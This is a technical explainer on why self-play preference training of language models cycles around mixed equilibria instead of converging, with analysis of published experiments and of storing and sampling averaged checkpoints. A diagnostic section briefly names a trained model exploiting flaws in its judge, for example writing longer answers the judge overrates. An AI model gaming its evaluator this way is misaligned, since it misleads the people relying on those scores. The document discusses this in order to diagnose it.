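| a | 0.200 | −0.11 | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| b | 0.500 | −0.04 | 0.480 | 0.478 |
| c | 0.300 | +0.14 | 0.345 | 0.343 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.0046, whose logarithm is 0.0046. The divergence rises from 0.122 to 0.127, even though two of the three probabilities have moved towards their equilibrium values. Exploitability falls from 0.140 to 0.138 because the policy happens to be on a part of the orbit where exploitability declines. A developer who measured exploitability before and after this step would see an improvement.

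In log-probabilities, each update moves the policy a finite distance in a straight line, along the tangent to its orbit. The orbit curves around the equilibrium, so the step ends outside the orbit. *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, 2021) describes the same effect in terms of physics. The continuous dynamics form a Hamiltonian system, which conserves energy like a frictionless pendulum, and the usual discrete algorithms amount to Euler's method, which approximates such systems badly.

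In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove that when two players use multiplicative weights in a game with a full-support equilibrium, their policies move away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some response has probability zero. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung (2018) independently proves the same result for constant step sizes up to 1/4 and payoffs between −1 and 1. The argument is by contradiction. If the divergence stayed below some limit, the policy would remain in a region that excludes both the boundary and the equilibrium. Throughout that region log Zₜ would exceed some fixed positive number, so the divergence would pass the limit after finitely many rounds.

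Responses whose probabilities fall close to zero can recover. Cheung shows that if a two-player game has a unique equilibrium with full support and the step size is small enough, at least two probabilities fall below every positive threshold infinitely often, and infinitely often climb back above a fixed level. In the three-response game, the theorem covers step sizes below about 0.016 and guarantees recoveries to a probability of at least about 0.016. Cheung leaves open whether every probability behaves this way. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, a 2020 analysis of how learning rules expand or contract volume, adds that behaviour near the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero, can be highly unpredictable, but also mentions more regular patterns in games with few dimensions.

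The outward drift limits how good any single checkpoint can be. Exploitability grows in proportion to distance along any straight line from the equilibrium. Since no update reduces the divergence, no later checkpoint can be less exploitable than the best policy on the orbit where training began. In the three-response game, every checkpoint from a run that starts at the equal split has an exploitability of at least 0.016. The regret bound guarantees that the average policy has an exploitability of at most 0.01 after about 5,500 rounds, which is lower than any checkpoint from that run can reach.

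### Why a smaller step size does not help

For small steps, log Zₜ is approximately η²V/2, where V is the variance of the margins under the current policy. In the worked step V is 0.0091, which predicts a rise of 0.0046, as observed. Halving the step size cuts the drift per round to a quarter. A lap then takes twice as many rounds, so the drift per lap falls by half.

The following figures are for the three-response game close to its equilibrium.

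| Step size | Rounds per lap | Rounds until the divergence doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 30 | about 16 |
| 0.1 | about 300 | about 1,600 |
| 0.01 | about 3,000 | about 159,000 |

With a step size of 1, the divergence doubles twice in a lap around the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.01, the divergence takes more than 50 laps to double once, and the path looks almost like a closed orbit. The policy still circles the equilibrium, so the final policy depends on where in the orbit the run stopped.

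The step size that gives the best regret bound, √(8D/T), limits the drift, because log Zₜ is at most η²/8 and the divergence therefore grows by at most D over a run of any length. The number of laps, however, increases with √T. A run of 5,500 rounds from the equal split uses a step size of 0.04 and completes about seven laps, while the divergence grows by roughly half. Longer runs improve the average because they contain more laps, but they don't improve the last checkpoint.

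Shrinking the steps during training does not solve the problem either, because Zₜ is at least 1 at every step size. The policy keeps circling if the steps shrink slowly. If they shrink so fast that their sum is finite, it stops, but no closer to equilibrium than it started. Bailey and Piliouras's result on movement away from equilibrium also covers decreasing step sizes, as well as gradient descent and the other algorithms in its family.

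One could also replace Euler's method with a better approximation. Bailey analyses gradient descent in which the players take turns, each responding to the other's newest strategy. With suitable fixed step sizes, this version keeps a modified energy constant, so the drift disappears and the average converges at a rate of 1/T, but the strategies still approximately cycle. The analysis mostly concerns games in which strategies are unrestricted vectors instead of probabilities, and a single self-playing policy has no separate opponent to take turns with.

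The drift also leaves a trace in the average policy. With finite steps, the averaging identity becomes

J(y, π̄) = (log π_{T+1}(y) − log π₁(y) + Σₜ log Zₜ) / (ηT)

Probabilities sum to one, so at least one response ends the run no less probable than it began. That response has a margin of at least Σₜ log Zₜ/(ηT) against the average. The exploitability of the average is therefore at least the total outward drift divided by the learning time. Cheung derives a similar lower bound on regret for two players, and notes that when the step size is held constant forever, the standard proofs only bound the regret per round by a multiple of the step size. Those proofs do not show whether the average converges all the way.

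*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves that in the smallest games, with two players and two strategies each, regret under gradient descent with a fixed step size grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even though the equilibrium repels the players. The average policy therefore approaches equilibrium, although the policies being averaged are all far from it.

### Noisy updates

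The analysis so far assumes exact margins, but a training run estimates them from a handful of sampled responses. On average, the estimation errors also push the policy away from the equilibrium instead of cancelling out.

When training uses an unbiased estimate of each margin, the divergence changes by the logarithm of the new normaliser minus η times the estimated margin of π*. The second term averages to zero, and by Jensen's inequality the first averages at least zero. With estimated margins, the divergence rises on average even at the equilibrium. The true margins are all zero there, so exact updates would leave the policy in place, but estimates from samples are not all zero, and this noise moves the policy away.

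In the three-response game, suppose the policy is exactly (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) and the update compares every response with a single sampled opponent. One step with η = 1 raises the divergence from zero to 0.043 on average, about nine times the increase from the exact step worked out above. Averaging over k sampled opponents divides this increase by roughly k.

Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, analyze the long-run effect of such noise. In their model, each player draws one response from its current policy and then updates, at a fixed learning rate, using the payoff that each of its possible responses would have earned against the opponent's draw. If the game has a full-support equilibrium with rational probabilities, the share of rounds spent in any closed region away from the boundary tends to zero, and once the players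 have left such a region, the expected time to return is infinite. For two players using multiplicative weights, they prove the stronger result that play approaches pure strategies. Each player is then almost certain to give one particular response, typically the one with the best record so far, and an opponent can exploit this predictability. With exact updates, play is known only to approach the boundary, where a policy can still mix most of its responses.

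These results concern the limit of infinitely many rounds, so they do not show how far a short fine-tuning run will drift. Their model is also more favourable than practice in one respect, since it updates every response in every round, including those the policy almost never writes. A language model learns mainly from responses it has sampled. If the probability of a falls to one in a billion during an unfavourable phase, the exact algorithm will eventually raise it again, but a run that draws a few responses per prompt will probably never sample a. Training on similar responses could still make a more likely. If it does not, the run can get stuck with whichever responses were common when the others became too rare to sample.

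### When the final policy does converge

The single policies circle the equilibrium only if it mixes responses with different margins against one another. Mertikopoulos and colleagues observe that their dynamics converge when the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always gives the same response. In a preference game, this means one response y* beats every other.

The speed of convergence follows from the odds of y*. Write p for its probability and, as before, δ for its smallest margin against any other response, so that its margin against the current policy is at least δ(1 − p). The differential equation then gives

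d/dt log(p/(1 − p)) = m(y*)/(1 − p) ≥ δ

The odds of y* therefore grow at least as fast as e^(δt). By Hoeffding's lemma, finite steps reduce the guaranteed gain in log-odds per round to ηδ − η²/8, which is still positive for any step size η below 8δ. The exploitability is at most (1 − p)/2, so it eventually falls exponentially for the last checkpoint, without any averaging.

With δ = 0.1 and the best step size for this bound, 4δ = 0.4, the log-odds rise by at least 0.02 per round. If the starting model gives y* a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the final policy has an exploitability of at most 0.05 after about 5,100 rounds. For a narrower majority, with δ = 0.01, the same calculation gives about 511,000 rounds, and the other responses can keep circling among themselves in the meantime. Convergence in theory may then make no difference to a run of realistic length.

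Preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model fall under this case whenever a single response has the highest score. A lead of 0.4 over the runner-up corresponds to a win rate of 60 per cent, or δ = 0.1. The top response also has the largest margin in every round, so exact updates raise its odds at any step size. The policy still converges if several responses tie exactly for the top score, as perfect paraphrases would. Their margins are always equal, so their proportions relative to one another stay fixed while they displace all other responses. The final policy is a mixture of them, and every such mixture is a Nash policy.

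Swamy and colleagues prove the faster rate for such games under a stricter condition. One candidate must beat all others by more than Δ, measured on a scale that doubles the margin, and no preference between the others may exceed Δ in size. The duality gap of the average policy then shrinks in proportion to N log T/(ΔT), where N is the number of candidates. A more general version allows several nearly tied winners.

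This result is also stated for the average policy, but its proof bounds the single policies too, because it shows that the probability of each losing candidate falls exponentially from round to round. That rate is divided by N, whereas the odds argument depends only on the initial probability of y*. The cap on preferences between the other candidates also excludes many Bradley-Terry populations. For example, if the second-best response beats a very poor one 95 per cent of the time but the best beats the second-best only 60 per cent of the time, the condition fails, although the final policy still converges.

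Each prompt has its own game, so the same model may converge on prompts with a clear winner and circle on the rest. Where it circles, it will generally be at different points in the cycle on different prompts, with exploitability rising on some and falling on others. An evaluation that averages over thousands of prompts can then show a steady win rate while the model's answers to individual prompts keep changing.

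## What experiments show about cycling

In games small enough for researchers to compute exploitability exactly, final policies behave much as the theory predicts. For language models, researchers measure win rates against a few other models, and the results are harder to interpret.

### The three-response game with sampled preferences

In *COMAL*, Liu and colleagues ran several training algorithms on the three-response game. With exact margins, multiplicative weights moved away from the equilibrium. The researchers then gave the algorithms only sampled comparisons, as in real training, but used enough per round to keep sampling error small. Iterative IPO, which repeats the IPO step on fresh responses, cycled in the same way. SPPO did too, so treating log Zₜ as zero made little difference here. With their step size of 0.3, a lap near the equilibrium takes about 100 rounds and the divergence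 doubles in about 180, so runs of several thousand rounds were long enough to show both the circling and the outward drift.

Liu and colleagues also tested Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons under the Bradley-Terry assumption without a separate reward model. Iterative DPO swung between policies that each gave a single response almost every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that each round of DPO ends close to such a policy, and that the next batch of comparisons then favours a different response, which the policy moves towards. Because the preferences form a loop, the process never settles on one response.

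The DPO loss tends to produce large policy updates. Suppose that b beats a in a fraction p of the recorded comparisons. An exact fit to that pair multiplies the odds of b over a by (p/(1 − p))^η. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.3, the factor is 1.93 per round. When the policy almost always answers a, multiplicative weights with the same step size multiplies the odds by only 1.13. Raising the odds of b from 1 to 1,000 to even would take about 11 rounds of DPO at this rate, but about 58 rounds of multiplicative weights. If b wins every recorded comparison, then p = 1 and the DPO factor is infinite, whatever the value of η.

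Swamy and colleagues tested a different approach based on rewards. They combined three populations, each with consistent preferences over three options, in proportions that made the pooled preferences cyclic. Their self-play method came very close to the equilibrium, which they say agrees with their theorem on the average policy. When they used a reward model and kept retraining it on fresh comparisons, the policy typically settled on a single option, far from the equilibrium. They had expected that frequent retraining might be enough to reach the equilibrium on average. The policy may have stayed at one option, while iterative DPO kept moving, because a policy that has stopped sampling the alternatives produces no comparisons that could change it.

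### Poker and a simulated ant

Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards and one round of betting, in which good play requires bluffing at random. It is small enough that the duality gap can be computed exactly, yet researchers can train neural networks to play it. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested standard deep reinforcement learning methods on the game and found that the final policies converged poorly. The problem therefore also occurs with neural networks, but cycling may not be the cause, since noisy gradient estimates can also keep a policy away from equilibrium.

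The clearest example of cycling with a neural network comes from a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, that walks on a flat plane. Swamy and colleagues defined preferences between its runs based on where they end. A run loses to any run that ends in the 45-degree slice ahead of its own, and within a slice the run that ends further from the centre wins. No direction is best under this rule, and by symmetry an equilibrium policy spreads its end positions evenly over all directions and keeps a minimum distance from the centre.

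The ant trained against a short queue of its own recent runs. During training, its end position moved in full circles with a radius of about 10. Plotted together, these positions resemble the equilibrium. But if a single checkpoint ends most of its runs in roughly the same direction, an opponent that ends slightly further around the circle beats it almost every time, and the checkpoint's exploitability is close to 0.5.

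### Up to 42 rounds with a small language model

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, researchers had rarely explored training language models for many rounds. They fine-tuned a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 64,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, split into six parts, and used one part in each round. The current model wrote five responses to each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter preference model compared them in pairs, and the best and worst responses became a training pair. The longest runs lasted 42 rounds, or seven passes over the prompts, and each round took about five hours on eight graphics processors.

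Besides iterative IPO, the COMAL paper tested Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), which penalises distance from a fixed reference model, and its own method, COMAL, which resets that reference model during training. The same preference model then judged the results on new prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, but after one pass over the prompts it fell behind the other algorithms and its outputs rapidly became longer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an inherent instability in the algorithm. INPO did better for longer, but its win rates began to fall after five passes.

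The table compares each algorithm's best and last checkpoints. The opponents are the starting model and two models that Liu and colleagues trained with a single round of DPO or IPO. Each cell gives the best checkpoint's win rate, then the last checkpoint's, in per cent.

| Algorithm | Against starting model | Against DPO | Against IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 67.3 → 67.3 | 62.4 → 62.4 | 58.8 → 58.8 |
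| INPO, weak penalty | 73.7 → 68.6 | 66.2 → 61.1 | 66.5 → 59.9 |
| INPO, strong penalty | 77.0 → 70.4 | 69.8 → 63.0 | 67.8 → 61.6 |
| COMAL | 74.5 → 74.5 | 70.6 → 67.8 | 68.8 → 65.1 |

The results don't follow the pattern one would expect from cycling. Iterative IPO, which cycles in the three-response game, scored lower than the other algorithms but did not decline from its own peak. Its best and last checkpoints have identical scores, so they are almost certainly the same checkpoint. INPO, which converges in the same game, dropped five to seven percentage points against every fixed opponent between its best checkpoint and its last.

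Some of the apparent decline comes from choosing the best of many noisy scores. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the highest of several such scores tends to overstate the checkpoint's quality. INPO's losses are probably too large and consistent to be explained fully by this selection effect. The best COMAL checkpoint's win rate of 51.3 per cent against the best INPO checkpoint is within one standard error of 50, so it is indistinguishable from a tie.

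These runs were also far from the conditions of the theorems. For iterative IPO, Liu and colleagues set 1/η to 0.002, a nominal step size of 500. The regret bound limits the average policy's exploitability to D/(ηT) + η/8. Exploitability can be at most 0.5, and the bound exceeds that for any step size above 4, so at the nominal setting the theorem gives no useful guarantee even for the average policy.

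The actual steps were much smaller than the nominal step size of 500. At that size, the IPO loss on a training pair reaches its minimum when the log-odds of the winner over the loser have risen by 250 nats. Each round had about 940 gradient steps with a learning rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the network almost certainly stopped well short of that increase. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that such methods only approximate the minimum in each round and that the errors accumulate. Since the effective step size is unknown, no one can say whether the 42 rounds covered several cycles or a small part of one.

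The convergence result for INPO has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues prove that the exact version converges if η ≤ τ/(τ² + ½), where η is the step size and τ is the strength of the penalty. They fixed ητ at one third in the language model runs, so the condition holds only for step sizes up to two thirds. The nominal step sizes were 100 and 500, so the theorem does not rule out oscillation as the cause of INPO's decline.

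### A collapse without preference cycles

The later version of *COMAL* adds larger models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, which Liu and colleagues trained for 18 rounds. On Llama-3, both iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated rapidly in the seventh round with a nominal step size of 500, but lowering the step size to 10 kept the runs stable. Neither algorithm deteriorated this way on Qwen2.5-7B.

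The judge in these runs was an equal mixture of two Bradley-Terry reward models, which Liu and colleagues chose to simulate disagreement among annotators. If the first model scores y above y′ by u and the second scores it above y′ by v, the probability that y beats y′ is

P(y beats y′) = ½σ(u) + ½σ(v)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). This exceeds one half when σ(u) > 1 − σ(v). Since 1 − σ(v) = σ(−v) and σ is increasing, the condition is simply u + v > 0. One response therefore beats another whenever the sum of its two scores is higher.

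A judge of this kind cannot produce a preference cycle. On every prompt, the response with the highest total score beats all the others, barring ties, so the final policy would converge under exact multiplicative weights with a small enough step size. The collapse on Llama-3 therefore cannot come from the policy circling a mixed equilibrium, but it may involve overshooting, because the updates were large.

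This argument depends on equal weights. A small change to the mixture would have allowed cycles, though mild ones. Suppose the first reward model has a weight of 60 per cent and the second 40 per cent, and their score differences are +2 and −4 for a against b, −1 and +2 for b against c, and −1 and +2 for c against a. Then a beats b 53.6 per cent of the time, b beats c 51.4 per cent of the time, and c beats a 51.4 per cent of the time.

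The timing of the collapse suggests that overfitting to reused prompts may have contributed. The six parts of the prompt set ran out after round six, so round seven was the first to reuse prompts. However, the Qwen2.5-7B runs reused theirs on the same schedule and remained stable. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extensive earlier training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct made further updates more delicate, which would also fit the improvement with smaller steps.

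The same experiments show that win rates against a fixed opponent can be a poor guide to how models perform against each other. The final COMAL checkpoint beat the best iterative IPO checkpoint in 60.3 per cent of comparisons and the DPO model in 78.6 per cent. Against the original Llama-3 model, however, COMAL had the lowest win rate of the three, at 90.4 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent for DPO and 94.2 per cent for iterative IPO. The judge's preferences had no cycles, so this reversal must come from differences in the size of the margins across prompts and opponents.

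### How to identify the cause of a decline

A falling win rate can come from cycling, overfitting to the training prompts, updates that damage the model, or the model learning to exploit flaws in the judge, for example by writing longer answers that the judge overrates. These causes should produce different results when each checkpoint plays against all earlier ones.

| Cause | Training judge, new prompts | Training judge, training prompts | Independent judge, new prompts |
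|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Beats recent checkpoints, loses to some older ones | Same pattern | Same pattern if the judges share the cycle |
| Overfitting to prompts | Loses to the peak checkpoint | Beats it | Loses to it |
| Damaging updates | Loses to the peak checkpoint | Loses to it | Loses to it |
| Exploiting the judge | Beats earlier checkpoints | Beats them | Loses to them |

Judge exploitation alone cannot easily explain the declines in the COMAL experiments, because Liu and colleagues evaluated the models with the same judge that supplied the training comparisons. A model that learns to exploit this judge should win more often, unless the exploit works only against its current opponent. They also used GPT-4 as an outside judge for Llama-3. The best iterative IPO checkpoint scored 50.6 on AlpacaEval, up from 25.0, and 43.8 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, up from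 21.3. The early gains therefore carried over to another judge. Testing the checkpoints from after the collapse with GPT-4 would show whether their scores fall under that judge too.

The decisive evidence of cycling is that which of two checkpoints wins depends on how far apart they are. Close to the equilibrium of the three-response game, each checkpoint beats those up to half a lap older and loses to those between half a lap and a full lap older. With a step size of 1, this reversal appears after about 15 rounds. On the orbit through (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), win rates between checkpoints stay between roughly 45 and 55 per cent, but an outside rival can win up to 66 per cent of the time. Comparing checkpoints with each other can therefore reveal a cycle while greatly understating how exploitable they are.

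For small orbits, the margin between two checkpoints depends on the number of rounds between them, not on their position in the cycle. The margins therefore don't cancel when an evaluation averages over prompts at different points in their cycles. If the cycles differ in length, the margins do cancel once the checkpoints are far enough apart. Detecting the reversal on a single prompt would take about 400 comparisons per pair of checkpoints, enough to make a margin of 0.05 twice its standard error.

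The full tournament takes little compute compared with training. A run of 42 rounds has 861 pairs of checkpoints, and comparing each pair once on each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts takes about 693,000 judgements. The models need to write only about 34,000 responses, because each checkpoint's response to a prompt can be reused in all its comparisons. Another useful test is to add the uniform mixture of all checkpoints as a competitor and train a rival against it. If the policy is cycling, the mixture should be much harder to exploit than a typical checkpoint. If the later checkpoints are just worse, including them should make the mixture easier to beat than the best checkpoint.

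Wang and colleagues describe a related failure, which they call overfitting to the opponent. They trained a language model with 2 billion parameters to give safer answers, once with three rounds of self-play and once without, using the same number of prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the self-play model beat the starting model on 79.5 per cent of prompts and lost on 9.6 per cent. The model trained without self-play won on 30.1 per cent and lost on 15.7 per cent. The rest were ties.

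The large share of ties suggests that the model trained without self-play may have changed less than the self-play model. In this method, each self-play update replaces both the opponent and the reference model that limits how far the policy can move. Without self-play, the policy probably stayed tied to the starting model, which would explain its smaller gain even if it did not overfit to its opponent. Such overfitting would make cycling more plausible, because specialising against one opponent is the first step of a cycle.

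### What published methods return

Swamy and colleagues' theorem covers the mixture of policies, but their practical algorithm keeps a single checkpoint. SPPO has the same gap. According to a comparison of earlier methods by Zhou and colleagues, the guarantees for INPO and Magnetic Preference Optimization cover the final policy, though INPO's applies only to a game with an added penalty. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no one who had implemented averaging the outputs of several language models.

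Most experiments are also too short to reveal a cycle. SPPO's language model runs lasted three rounds, and Liu and colleagues report that INPO was trained for at most three, which is one pass over the UltraFeedback prompts. Wang and colleagues ran three rounds in their safety experiments and four in their general ability experiments. Steady improvement in such short runs does not rule out cycling. In the three-response game, a policy that circles near the equilibrium keeps improving against its starting point for the first quarter of a lap, which takes seven to eight rounds with a step size of 1.

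The size of an improvement can help to distinguish real progress from cycling. In the safety experiments by Wang and colleagues, the win rate against the starting model rose from 51.8 to 69.9 and then 79.5 per cent over three rounds, while the loss rate fell from 21.7 to 9.6 per cent. Cycling on the orbit described above would give a lead of at most about 10 points, so most of the gain in safety is probably real progress, of the kind that comes from removing responses that lose to nearly everything.

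In the EGPO experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained several algorithms for the same number of epochs, compared the resulting models in pairs under the true preference function, and found that their own method did best. This design suits their purpose because it can identify the strongest algorithm at a particular stopping time, but it provides little evidence about cycling. Detecting cycling would require comparing checkpoints from the same run.

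### How often preferences are cyclic

How much this matters in practice depends on how many prompts have no response that beats every other. Liu et al. and Swamy et al. cite psychological research from 1954 and 1969 to support their assumption of cyclic preferences. Such research can show that cycles occur in human choices, but not how often they occur in comparisons between chatbot answers. The rate may also vary between judges, since a pairwise neural network can produce cyclic preferences, while an equal mixture of two reward models cannot.

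The win rates in *COMAL* are weak evidence against large cycles. The reported pairs of models form no cycle in the Qwen2-1.5B, Llama-3 or Qwen2.5-7B experiments, and COMAL comes first in each. However, each win rate averages over hundreds of prompts, so cycles that run in different directions on different prompts could cancel out. The tables also compare different algorithms, whose policies may differ from the sequence that a single run passes through.

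A direct measurement would take three responses to the same prompt, compare all three pairs and count the cycles. The count needs a baseline because noise also produces cycles. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that flips a coin each time appears cyclic on 25 per cent of triples. Three raters who each rank the responses at random produce a majority cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent could therefore come from genuine disagreement or from a mostly consistent judge that guesses when the answers are close. Repeating each comparison with the responses in both orders would help distinguish these explanations.

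Even an accurate rate for random triples could overstate the problem, because it would include loops among poor answers that all lose to a better one. The more relevant figure is the share of prompts with no majority winner among the strongest responses found during training, including those from earlier checkpoints.

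## Sampling from and storing a mixture of language models

On prompts where preferences form a cycle, only the average policy has a guarantee, so a developer may want to deploy it instead of the last checkpoint. Papers on self-play tend to rule this out because of the resources it would require. Zhou and colleagues call storing and running every past model prohibitive, and Wang and colleagues object to the overhead of "joint inference" with several models. Liu and colleagues write in a footnote that averaging the outputs of several language models requires serving all of them simultaneously. Whether that is true depends on how the developer wants to use the average policy.

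### Writing a response

To sample from the average policy, a program picks a number t between 1 and T at random and uses checkpoint t to generate the whole response. Only one model runs, so sampling takes the same computation as it would with a single deployed model. The other checkpoints can stay in storage but must remain available, because the next request may need any of them.

Poker programs have worked this way since 2019. Many of them use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a self-play algorithm whose equilibrium guarantee also applies to the average strategy. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) trains an extra network to approximate that average. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) instead stores the network from every round, draws one at the start of each game and uses it until the game ends. Choosing a move therefore takes the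 same amount of computation however many networks are stored. In a small poker game, this version was less exploitable than the one with the extra network because it avoided that network's approximation errors.

*DREAM* (2020), a later paper on poker algorithms, describes the extra disk space as a minor drawback. That was true for Steinberger's networks, which had fewer than 100,000 parameters each, so 25,000 of them would fit in 10 gigabytes. A language model with 8 billion parameters is at least 80,000 times as large as one of those networks. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* recommends storing the networks only if they are small and there are few rounds.

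### The next-token distribution

Some uses require the average policy's probability for each possible next token. Examples are searching for the most probable response and showing users how confident the model was in each word. The probability of a whole response y under the average policy is

π̄(y | x) = (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(y | x)

Let u be the text written so far and v a possible next token. Write πₜ(u | x) for the probability that checkpoint t begins its response with u, which is the product of its token probabilities up to that point. The probability of v after u is the probability of beginning with u and then v, divided by the probability of beginning with u:

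π̄(v | x, u) = Σₜ πₜ(u | x) πₜ(v | x, u) / Σₜ πₜ(u | x)

This is a weighted average of the checkpoints' own next-token distributions:

π̄(v | x, u) = Σₜ wₜ(u) πₜ(v | x, u), where wₜ(u) = πₜ(u | x) / Σₛ πₛ(u | x)

By Bayes' rule, wₜ(u) is the probability that checkpoint t is generating the text, given the text so far. All weights start at 1/T. After each token, the program multiplies every checkpoint's weight by the probability that checkpoint gave to the token, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Each token requires a pass through all T networks. Steinberger uses the same formula for poker, where each network's weight is proportional to the probability that it would have made the player's earlier moves.

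Suppose one of two checkpoints starts its response with "Yes" 80 per cent of the time and the other does so 20 per cent of the time. After "Yes", their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first gives the next token "and" a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.1, the average policy gives it 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. With equal weights, the probability would be 0.30.

Small differences between two checkpoints are enough to identify which one generated a long response. If the generating checkpoint's next-token distribution has a KL divergence of 0.05 nats from the other's, the log-odds in its favour grow by 0.05 per token on average. Starting from even odds, they reach an average of 5 after 100 tokens, which corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1.

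Swamy and colleagues point out that a weighted average of policies is itself a single policy, so in their setting nobody has to maintain a distribution over policies. For text, the formula above describes that single policy exactly. But their argument assumes that the set of policies contains every average of its members, which is generally not true of the policies that one network architecture can represent. Without a new network that can represent the average, the developer still needs all T checkpoints to compute it.

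### Averaging tokens with equal weights

Averaging the T next-token distributions with equal weights gives a different policy. Suppose that responses have two tokens and that there are two checkpoints, one that always chooses A and one that always chooses B, whatever came before. The average policy produces AA half the time and BB half the time. Once the first token is A, the second checkpoint's weight is zero, so the next token must be A. With equal weights, the second token is A or B with equal probability, so AA, AB, BA and BB each have probability one quarter.

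One of the two policies can be much more exploitable than the other. Suppose that AA and BB tie with each other and that each beats both AB and BA 90 per cent of the time. The true mixture is then a Nash policy. Against the policy with equal weights, however, a rival that always writes AA wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70 per cent of the time. The problem gets worse as responses get longer. With ten-token responses, the policy with equal weights would write all A's or all B's only 0.2 per cent of the time.

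Drawing a new checkpoint at random for every token has exactly the same effect as equal weights, so a program that switches models in the middle of a response also samples from the wrong policy. The damage would usually be milder than in the example, because a real language model conditions on the text so far and tends to continue it sensibly. But even a coherent response may be one that no single checkpoint would have written, and the theorem about the average policy does not apply to responses sampled this way.

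### The likelihood of a response

Further training may require the average policy's probability for a finished response. Preference losses such as DPO and IPO compare a response's log-probability under the policy in training with its log-probability under a reference policy. If the reference is the average policy, every checkpoint has to score every response in the training data, but only once, because the scores do not change during training. For 64,000 prompts with two responses each, this would take about 5.4 million forward passes with 42 checkpoints and 2.56 billion with 20,000.

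A penalty on the KL divergence between the average policy and a reference policy ρ also depends on these likelihoods. Bounds on the divergence are much cheaper to obtain. Writing out the definitions gives

KL(π̄‖ρ) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(πₜ‖ρ) − (1/T) Σₜ KL(πₜ‖π̄)

The last term is never negative, and it is at most log T because π̄ gives every response at least 1/T of the probability that πₜ gives it. The average divergence of the individual checkpoints is therefore an upper bound on the divergence of the average policy. It is too high by at most log T, which is 1.1 nats for three checkpoints and 9.9 nats for 20,000. Estimating the bound requires only sampling responses from randomly drawn checkpoints and computing each response's log-probability under the checkpoint that generated it and under the reference.

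The table compares the work for a response of 100 tokens.

| Task | Checkpoints that run | Passes through a network |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the response | 1 | 100 |
| Computing the next-token distribution at every position while writing | T | 100 × T |
| Computing the likelihood of the finished response | T | T |

Scoring takes only one pass per checkpoint because a network can process all the tokens of a finished text together. The footnote by Liu and colleagues is therefore correct about next-token distributions. It is also correct about likelihoods, with the qualification that all T checkpoints have to score the response, though they can do so one after another, without being in memory at the same time. It is wrong about sampling, which is all a chatbot needs to do to answer its users.

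### Storing full copies

At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes. Three checkpoints take 48 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The 20,000 rounds that the regret bound requires in an earlier example would produce 320 terabytes of checkpoints. Keeping them all in graphics memory would take 4,000 such processors, with no room left for computation.

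Disk space is unlikely to stop such a project. Sixteen 20-terabyte hard drives could hold the checkpoints from 20,000 rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter model. At the pace of the COMAL runs, about five hours per round, those rounds would take more than 11 years.

Neighbouring checkpoints are also similar enough that a developer could keep fewer of them. One exact multiplicative weights update with step size η changes the policy's win rate against any rival by at most η/4. For a target exploitability of 0.05, the step size is 0.2, so the win rate changes by at most 0.05 per round. If the developer keeps the second of every four consecutive checkpoints and uses it in place of the other three, the substitute is on average one round away from the checkpoint it represents. Exploitability therefore rises by at most 0.05, to 0.10, while storage falls to 80 terabytes. The actual increase in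 exploitability is probably far smaller, since few margins are near the extremes.

Spacing the checkpoints evenly matters because a random subset can contain too many from one part of a cycle and too few from another. Steinberger's program performed worse when it ran out of room and kept only a random subset of its networks.

### Adapters on a shared base model

The cost falls much further if the checkpoints share most of their parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights of a model unchanged and trains a small addition to some of its weight matrices. If W is an original matrix with h rows and d columns, the adapted layer turns an input x into

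x(W + AB) = xW + xAB

where A has h rows and r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and the rank r is much smaller than h or d. A checkpoint then consists of the matrices A and B, known together as an adapter.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for serving thousands of adapters on one base model, and its standard configurations show how small adapters can be. One of its test models, Llama-7B, has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, and LoRA typically changes four attention matrices per layer. At rank 8, each of these matrices needs 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 additional parameters, so the whole adapter has 8.4 million parameters and takes up 16.8 megabytes, about a thousandth of a full copy of the model. At rank 64, the highest tested, it takes up 134 megabytes.

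The adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model of the same width and depth are about the same size. The adapter columns leave out the single shared copy of the base model, which adds 16 gigabytes.

| Checkpoints | Full copies | Rank-8 adapters | Rank-64 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 GB | 0.05 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 42 | 672 GB | 0.7 GB | 5.6 GB |
| 20,000 | 320 TB | 336 GB | 2.7 TB |

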